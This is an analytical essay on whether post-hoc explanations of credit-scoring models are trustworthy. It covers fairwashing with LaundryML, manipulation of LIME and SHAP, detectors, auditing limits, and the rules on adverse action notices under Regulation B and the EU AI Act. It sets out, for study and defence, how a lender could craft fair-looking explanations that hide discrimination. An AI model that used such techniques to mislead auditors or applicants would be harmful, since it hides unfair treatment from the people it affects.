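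Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this kind of choice. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, which are short series of if-then rules that apply in order until one fits. It favours lists that reproduce the unfair model's decisions but treat the groups more equally, and the company can pick the most convenient one. Two measures guide the choice:

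$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[c(x) = b(x)],$$

$$\text{unfairness}(c) = \bigl|P(c(x) = 1 \mid s = 1) - P(c(x) = 1 \mid s = 0)\bigr|.$$

Here $b$ is the unfair model, $c$ is the rule list, $X$ is the set of people who demand an explanation, and $s$ is the group each person belongs to. Fidelity is the share of these people for whom the list and the model give the same outcome. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, since the list and the model can reach the same outcome in different ways. Unfairness is the gap between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes.

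On US census data, the model predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best rule list agreed with the model for 90.8 per cent of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. When Aïvodji and colleagues ran a separate auditing tool on both, gender was the second most important feature in the model and the least important in the rule list. On data about Florida defendants, the model had a racial gap of 17 points and the list had one of 8, but the list agreed with the model for only 74.8 per cent of people. An alert auditor might well reject an explanation that disagrees with the model for about a quarter of people.

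LaundryML can also produce an explanation for one person at a time. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women to whom the census model had given the unfavourable outcome. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave her the same outcome and showed no gap among people similar to her. However, a rule list in this version only has to match the model's outcome for that one person to count as faithful, which is a very weak requirement.

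### How close agreement can mislead

Suppose a lender's network approves 300 of 500 men and 235 of 500 women, or 60 and 47 per cent. An explanation that copies all these decisions, except that it approves 65 of the women whom the network refused, has a fidelity of 93.5 per cent. It looks fair because it approves 60 per cent of each group, but the 65 decisions it gets wrong account for the network's entire 13-point gap.

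More generally, if the disadvantaged group makes up a share $p$ of the applicants and the gap is $\Delta$, changing a share $p\Delta$ of the decisions is enough to hide the gap. If women were a tenth of the applicants, an explanation could hide the same 13-point gap with a fidelity of 98.7 per cent. High fidelity therefore protects small minorities least. LaundryML's lists had lower fidelity than this partly because a short list of rules can't pick out individual decisions so precisely.

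Even if an explanation matched every decision a model made, it would not establish the model's reasons. If nearly everyone in certain postcodes belongs to one ethnic group, a rule about postcodes can reproduce the decisions of a model that used ethnicity.

### New people and other models

The rule lists of 2019 tended to agree with the model slightly less often for people outside the group that had demanded an explanation. This suggested that an auditor could catch a dishonest company by testing its explanation on people outside that group. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that this check would miss most cases, because the explanations performed about as well on new people as on the original group. They used four measures of unfairness and four datasets, including one of 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users.

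Searching for a fair-looking explanation of an unfair model is mathematically the same task as training a model under a fairness constraint, with the unfair model's decisions as the training data. Techniques for keeping models fair for new people would therefore also help a deceptive explanation keep looking fair for them.

The explanations often worked for other models too. One matched a neural network's predictions for 95 per cent of people in the census data, and those of three other types of model for 93 to 95 per cent. Some other combinations failed, but a lender could often keep using the same misleading explanation after updating its model.

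In every combination tested, a simple logistic regression could show less than half the model's unfairness and still agree with it for at least 81 per cent of the defendants and 90 per cent of the credit card users. The credit result is less worrying because those models had gaps of only 2 or 3 points in their outcomes, so there was little unfairness to conceal.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest estimating the risk of fairwashing before trusting an explanation. An auditor would search all the simple models that reach a given fidelity for the one with the smallest gap between groups. If even that gap is close to the real model's, a company can't hide much discrimination with this type of explanation. By this measure, fairwashing was easier on the census data than on the defendant data.

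### Whether the results apply to neural networks

Slack and colleagues tested models that combined hand-written rules with a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), not a neural network. However, LIME and the version of SHAP they tested use only a model's outputs, so the same weakness exists whatever kind of model produces them. The success rates in the table might still differ for a trained neural network.

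The evidence on fairwashing is more direct. Aïvodji and colleagues got their main 2019 results from random forests, but they also found suitable rule lists for a small neural network. The 2021 experiments included deep networks throughout.

Explanations that use a network's derivatives can also be manipulated. Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, showed this mathematically and in experiments, and concluded that nobody should treat widely used explanation methods as proof of a fair decision process. Their remedy keeps only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary. Estimating those directions takes a lot of computation for large images.

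### Whether firms do this

These experiments prove that deception is possible, but none documents a firm practising it. The companies in Slack and colleagues' paper and in both fairwashing papers are hypothetical, and the 2021 paper treats real use as a future risk. The researchers used real datasets but wrote or trained the models themselves.

Firms in other industries have fooled regulators in a similar way. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and limited pollution only during them. This makes the scenario credible, but it is not evidence about lenders. A lack of known cases would not be very reassuring, since an applicant who is successfully deceived gets an ordinary-looking explanation and has no reason to complain.

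Intent is also hard to infer from a misleading explanation. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, show that an honest simple model can make an unfair one look fairer. Let $T$ be the share of the model's approvals that the explanation also approves, and $F$ the share of its refusals that the explanation wrongly approves. If both shares are the same for men and women, then

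$$\Delta_{\text{explanation}} = (T - F)\,\Delta_{\text{model}}.$$

With $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$, a gap of 13 points in the model appears as 10.4 points in the explanation, so the explanation understates the discrimination by a fifth even though nobody tried to hide it.

### Detecting manipulation

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes a defence against the manipulation of LIME and SHAP. An auditor compares the model's decision on each artificial input with its decisions on the most similar real cases. If the decisions conflict much more often for artificial inputs than for real ones, the model probably treats the two differently. The auditor can then discard the suspicious inputs, generate new ones and run the explanation again.

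On the same three datasets, this method detected every manipulated model without flagging any unmanipulated one, and in most cases it restored the protected feature to the top of the list. The margin was wider with SHAP than with LIME. With SHAP, unmanipulated models had suspicion scores of at most 0.00 and manipulated ones at least 0.12. With LIME, the highest score for an unmanipulated model was 0.11 and the lowest for a manipulated one was 0.12. Scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, so an auditor using LIME on an unfamiliar model would have little room for error.

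Carmichael and Scheirer also acknowledge that the auditor needs realistic data for comparison, which can be hard to collect, and must submit many queries without making the company suspicious. They did not test the case where a company manipulates its model's outputs only occasionally, which is harder to detect.

To detect fairwashing, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues compare an explanation's errors between groups. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the explanation approves 65 of the 265 women whom the network refused, or 25 per cent, but none of the refused men. An explanation that wasn't manipulated would usually have more similar error rates. Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, combines the differences between groups into one number and flags the explanation if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. It needs only the outcomes of the network and the explanation, and each person's group.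 The number rose with the degree of fairwashing in tests on several types of model, including deep networks.

A company that knows about the detector can partly work around it. One model of the Florida defendants had a racial gap of 21.4 points, but an explanation showing no gap passed at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest explanation that passed showed a gap of 10.7 points, half the real one. Lowering the threshold further would risk flagging honest companies, because their explanations never match their models perfectly. The detector also tests an explanation of the whole model, so it can't check the reasons in a single applicant's letter.

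Such checks assume that the auditor sees the model's real decisions, but a company could give the auditor false answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the company's answers with a second source of data. In its tests, the chance of detection was 80 per cent for one form of manipulation and 57 per cent for another.

### How much access an auditor needs

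Refused applicants could pool their letters and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters they would need. It treats a local explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the applicant. To check the rule, an auditor has to find other people in that region and compare the model's decisions about them with the rule.

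Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest such region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of decisions and explanations an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. If a region contains one applicant in 10,000, the auditor must collect 10,000 cases on average to find one person in it, and estimating an error rate takes more than one person.

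The regions can be far smaller than that. In one constructed example with $d$ features, any linear explanation at certain points either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, as in the German credit data, that share is less than one person in a billion. Real credit data may be much easier to audit, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of data with few features are auditable. Their framework does not cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region.

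They conclude that groups of users, even with the help of a campaigning organisation, can't guarantee that explanations of complex models are trustworthy. An outside auditor would need more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data, but they leave open what access would be enough. Passing their check would not make an explanation trustworthy either, because it could match the model locally and still mislead in some other way.

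### Proving that the software ran as declared

Companies resist giving auditors such access because they want to keep their models secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to verify part of the process without disclosing the model. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant check that a calculation is correct without learning anything else about the secret data used in it. The lender and the applicant each contribute a random number to the choice of LIME's artificial inputs, so the lender can't keep drawing new inputs until it likes the result.

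For neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds. The system prevents a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from inventing the scores.

The proof does not make LIME faithful. If the committed model treats artificial inputs differently from real people, as Slack and colleagues' models do, LIME will run exactly as declared and return a harmless-looking reason, and the proof will still be valid. The lender may also have committed to settings that suit it. To catch either problem, someone must still examine the model's behaviour or the choice of settings.

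## Whether the explanations meet the legal duties

A US creditor that wants to check whether its notices name the right factors needs a measure of faithfulness, and the choice of measure can decide which notice looks accurate. Shanklin and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has only four features. Read as a credit model, it gives one applicant a score of 20 in favour of refusal. Changing her first feature to a neutral value lowers the score by 12, while changing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The features interact, so changing two together can have a different effect from the sum. Three explanations each pick out two features as the reasons:

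| Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| first and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on a different measure, and Regulation B does not specify which measure to use. Infidelity checks attribution scores, which the applicant never sees because the notice does not include them. Comprehensiveness seems to fit the ban on leaving out a principal reason better, because a high value means little support for the refusal remains without the named factors. But here the notice with the higher comprehensiveness omits the first feature, which has by far the largest effect on its own.

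### How a Shapley ranking can omit the most useful reason

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in a notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their log-odds of default among the factors. (If $p$ is the probability of default, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

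Shanklin and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. A short credit history and high utilisation, meaning that the applicant uses much of her credit limit, together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (late or missed payments) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. A short history contributes nothing if it is included before high utilisation and 4 if it is included afterwards, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. High utilisation also has a Shapley value of 2.

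| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries, though correcting either of the other factors would help more. Suppose the applicant's log-odds of default are 1, which is a risk of 73 per cent, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 per cent. Correcting only her utilisation would cut the risk to 5 per cent and get her the loan. Correcting only the delinquency would leave it at 12 per cent, and correcting only the inquiries would leave it at 18 per cent. If the utilisation figure in her file is a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

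Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty of 4, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking gives both factors zero. Their Shapley values are again 2 each. The same Shapley values can therefore describe an applicant who needs to fix one problem or one who needs to fix two.

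A notice with four reasons would avoid the omission in the example, and the official comments on Regulation B suggest that listing more than four is unlikely to help. But a model with hundreds of features may have many more possible reasons. The regulation does not define how to divide responsibility among interacting factors, so a creditor could defend the two-reason notice even though it defeats one of the law's purposes.

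The law gives more guidance on the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval line, because a notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it. One of the two methods in the official comments uses a comparison of this kind. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows a reference near the line, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. A notice based on that profile could list a factor on which the applicant did as well as people who narrowly qualified.

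### Tests of commercial tools

The largest test of explanation tools for these notices gives lenders some encouragement. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, evaluated tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source tools. They worked with FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and JPMorgan Chase was among the project's funders. They built four credit card models from a representative sample of US credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017:

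- a logistic regression with more than 40 features;
- a simple neural network that used a small set of features;
- a model that adds up many decision trees;
- a complex neural network that used several hundred features.

Every company applied its tools to the same models, and four also supplied their own models. Blattner and colleagues judged the tools on fidelity (whether they reliably identified features related to the model's decisions), consistency (whether different tools identified the same features) and usability (whether the information helped with a task, such as improving an applicant's chance of approval). They applied the tools to adverse action notices, disparities between groups and model risk management.

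In all three areas, some tools identified relevant information about the models, but none performed best on every task. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) also found some tools reliable even for complex models, provided users chose a suitable tool and interpreted its results with an understanding of the data.

This counts against the view that post-hoc explanations of credit models are worthless, but it does not show that they meet Regulation B, because a feature can be related to a decision without being a principal reason for it. The companies also had a strong incentive to make their tools perform well, which a lender with something to hide would not have. Because quality varied by task, a lender has to test a tool on its own model and for this purpose rather than rely on the tool's general reputation.

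### The argument from opposed interests

The EU duties exist largely so that people can challenge decisions, which makes the conflict between the parties more important. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for such duties. An adversarial context is one in which the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposed interests. Their argument has six steps:

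1. The purposes of the duties, such as contesting a decision, require true explanations.
2. A bank that expects a challenge has no incentive to give the applicant useful grounds for one.
3. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so many different explanations are defensible.
4. The bank chooses among them, because it selects the model, the explanation method, the settings and the comparison data.
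5. An outsider can't prove that the bank chose wrongly, since there is no correct explanation to compare with.
6. An examiner with enough access to check the explanations could test the model's decisions directly, and would then have no need of the explanations.

The experiments mainly support the third and fourth steps. In the German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations even where they agreed. In another example, switching SHAP's comparison data from one population group to everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. A bank can therefore get a convenient explanation through its choice of counterfactual, model or comparison data, without falsifying anything.

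The fifth step goes too far, because some statements about a model are false even if it has no uniquely correct ranking of reasons. If changing the age of an applicant's car never affects the output, a notice that gives the car's age as a reason is wrong, and anyone who can query the model can gather evidence of that. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable explanations. Their argument is strongest when a bank chooses among true statements.

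The sixth step holds for a regulator looking for discrimination, but an applicant usually can't query the model. She is the one with the legal right to an explanation, and she wants to know why she was refused. The second step doesn't always hold either, because a lender gains when a refused applicant fixes the problem and returns as a good customer.

Bordt and colleagues wrote about a draft of the AI Act that did not yet contain Article 86. They concluded that if the final act required a strong form of explainability for high-risk systems, nobody could use black boxes in them. Article 86 requires an explanation of a decision's main elements, which does not have to identify a unique true reason, so the act probably still allows black boxes in high-risk systems.

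### The case for counterfactuals

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals in 2018 to help people understand, contest and alter automated decisions without needing to understand the model's internal workings. Their proposal partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because a counterfactual is one definite claim that can be tested. If a bank writes that an applicant would have received the loan with 10,000 euros more income, an examiner can check whether that is true by raising the income in the application by that amount and running the model again, with no need to agree on a measure of faithfulness.

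The Court of Justice accepted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that counterfactual information could be enough. But with more than 100 true counterfactuals available, a bank can choose which one to send. A regulator could narrow the choice by requiring the nearest counterfactual under a fixed measure of distance. If the bank set the measure, it would keep much of its discretion.

A counterfactual can also go out of date, because the bank may replace its model while an applicant spends a year following its advice. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from a model built of decision trees, and fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. A change of model matters less for contesting the original refusal, which is the purpose the Court emphasised.

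In the United States, a single counterfactual is a risky substitute for the usual list of reasons because the rules prohibit leaving out a principal reason. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, telling the applicant to reduce her utilisation would be accurate and useful, but a notice giving only that reason would omit her missed payments.

### A ranking of methods for the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to calculate which methods best suit the act. They gave ten methods scores from 1 to 5 on seven properties and weighted the properties by how strongly they thought each article required them. For Article 86, the total is the average of faithfulness, robustness and brevity on a scale up to 1. SHAP came first:

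$$\frac{1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60}{3} = 0.80.$$

Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68.

The property scores behind these figures are expert judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues then changed every one using the research literature. SHAP received full marks for naming only features that matter and for naming all of them, on the assumption that the software computes exact values. But Amoukou and Brunel found that even exact Shapley values can't reliably detect locally important features, which casts doubt on those marks. If both marks were 3 instead of 5, SHAP's total would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would come first.

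Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the property scores, where most of the uncertainty lies. Averaging is also a strange way to assess a legal duty, because a high score on one property can offset a low score on a mandatory one. They treat stability as mandatory under Article 86, yet Anchors got the lowest possible stability score and still came second because its rules are short. A court would not excuse an unreliable explanation for being brief. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the totals do not prove compliance and offer them as a guide to promising methods.

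### What legal experts thought of sample explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed explanations to specialists in data protection law. They contacted about 30 experts, of whom nine completed a questionnaire, and they held six follow-up interviews. In the scenario, a bank used a random forest to refuse a loan. The experts took the role of the bank's legal adviser and assessed several kinds of explanation:

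- a SHAP chart of the whole model;
- a SHAP chart of the single decision;
- a table of altered applications that would have succeeded, produced by a program called DiCE;
- a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one that fitted the refusal and one that would have led to approval.

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They considered the chart of the whole model especially unhelpful because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. A small majority thought the DiCE table would help a customer contest the decision, but the experts generally considered both the table and the SHAP chart of the single decision inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Their answers differed little between cases where the model had correctly classified the customer as high-risk and cases where it had not.

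State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The study had few participants, and only four assessed LORE, so it can't establish how lawyers in general would respond. One interviewee described the samples as a good intermediate stage before a final product. Several wanted plain text alongside the charts, which a bank could easily add.

The criticism is more significant because the study assumed that the explanations were truthful. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail the EU requirements of clarity. Better wording would help, but it could also make an unfaithful explanation more convincing. The assumption of truthfulness may also explain why questionnaire respondents raised no concern about a conflict of interest between bank and customer, although some interviewees did see one.

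### Justifications and human reasons

Some of the experts wanted the bank to justify its decision, as Górski also proposes. He distinguishes how a decision-maker reaches a result from the reasons that support it. A judge's intuition or mood may influence a ruling, but the judgment has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them. Under Polish law, a judge who relies on an expert can't just say that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank should likewise have to do more than cite a credit score.

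Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive sets a standard for such a justification. Creditors must assess relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. A consumer who learned that the bank had counted her choice of phone against her could ask how that met the standard, and a SHAP score for the phone would not explain it.

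But a justification is only useful for this if it concerns the factors the model used. Otherwise, the bank could refuse her because of her phone and defend the refusal with a persuasive argument about her debts. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation software, with logical rules as a safeguard. Much would depend on that safeguard, because language models in Veldanda's experiment readily justified opposite decisions on the same facts.

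People also invent reasons for their decisions after the fact. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers, whose thinking is often opaque. Górski similarly says that nobody expects a judge to disclose how their neurons fired. By this argument, if the law accepts a loan officer's sincere but possibly mistaken account, it should also accept an imperfect account of a neural network.

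The objection works against a demand for complete insight into the network, but none of the four duties requires that. It is weaker against a demand for accuracy. Regulation B's accuracy rule covers human judgement as well as scoring systems, so a loan officer who invents a reason also breaks it, even though such violations are hard to prove.

A court can question a loan officer about her reasons and compare them with her other decisions. It can't question explanation software, but an examiner can rerun the model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a person's past decision. It is therefore reasonable to expect a lender to check its explanations against the model more thoroughly than anyone could check a human's reasons. The comparison with a human decision-maker doesn't hold when an employee writes the reasons for a refusal that a network produced, because the employee has no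 memory of making that judgement.

### Alternatives to post-hoc explanation

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit data usually do.

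An additive scorecard removes the difficulty in Shanklin and colleagues' example because its factors don't interact, so the two ways of ranking reasons agree. The lender still has to choose the reference, and a scorecard with hundreds of features could be hard to read. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this between parties with opposed interests.

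Lenders that reject Rudin's advice often do so because complex models may predict better. FinRegLab notes that greater accuracy could help lenders extend credit to millions of people whom traditional models assess poorly. It also describes a compromise in which lenders limit a model's complexity from the start and use post-hoc methods to explain what remains unclear.

Another remedy is for the lender to disclose more about the explanation itself, including the method, its settings, the comparison group and what the result does not imply. This would make it harder for a lender to switch methods from case to case, and a regulator could compare the lender's choices with normal practice. It would do little for most applicants, who already struggle with the charts. As Bordt and colleagues point out, even full access to the code and training data would not identify one correct explanation. It would,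 however, expose careless or deceptive use of the software.

An examiner can test outcomes without relying on explanations, by running the model on a chosen set of applications and comparing approval rates between groups. In the earlier example of a network that approves 60 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, women's approval rate is 0.78 of men's, whatever reasons the lender gives in its letters. The examiner still needs assurance that the lender has supplied the model it uses.

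FinRegLab's results also favour this approach for reducing disparities. Lenders have traditionally identified the features that contribute most to a disparity, then removed or adjusted them. When the researchers tested these strategies, the models became less accurate with little or no gain in fairness. Automated searches that generated many alternative models found some that were fairer and more accurate than those the traditional strategies produced, without first explaining how the original model worked.

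US lenders now have less legal reason to compare approval rates between groups. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the 2026 rule removed the test for disparate impact from Regulation B. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, and they must still send notices to applicants they refuse. Comparing approval rates can't replace those notices, because it doesn't show why a particular applicant was refused. If a refused applicant's credit file contains someone else's debt, the comparison won't reveal the mistake, but she would know what to check if her notice correctly named the debt.
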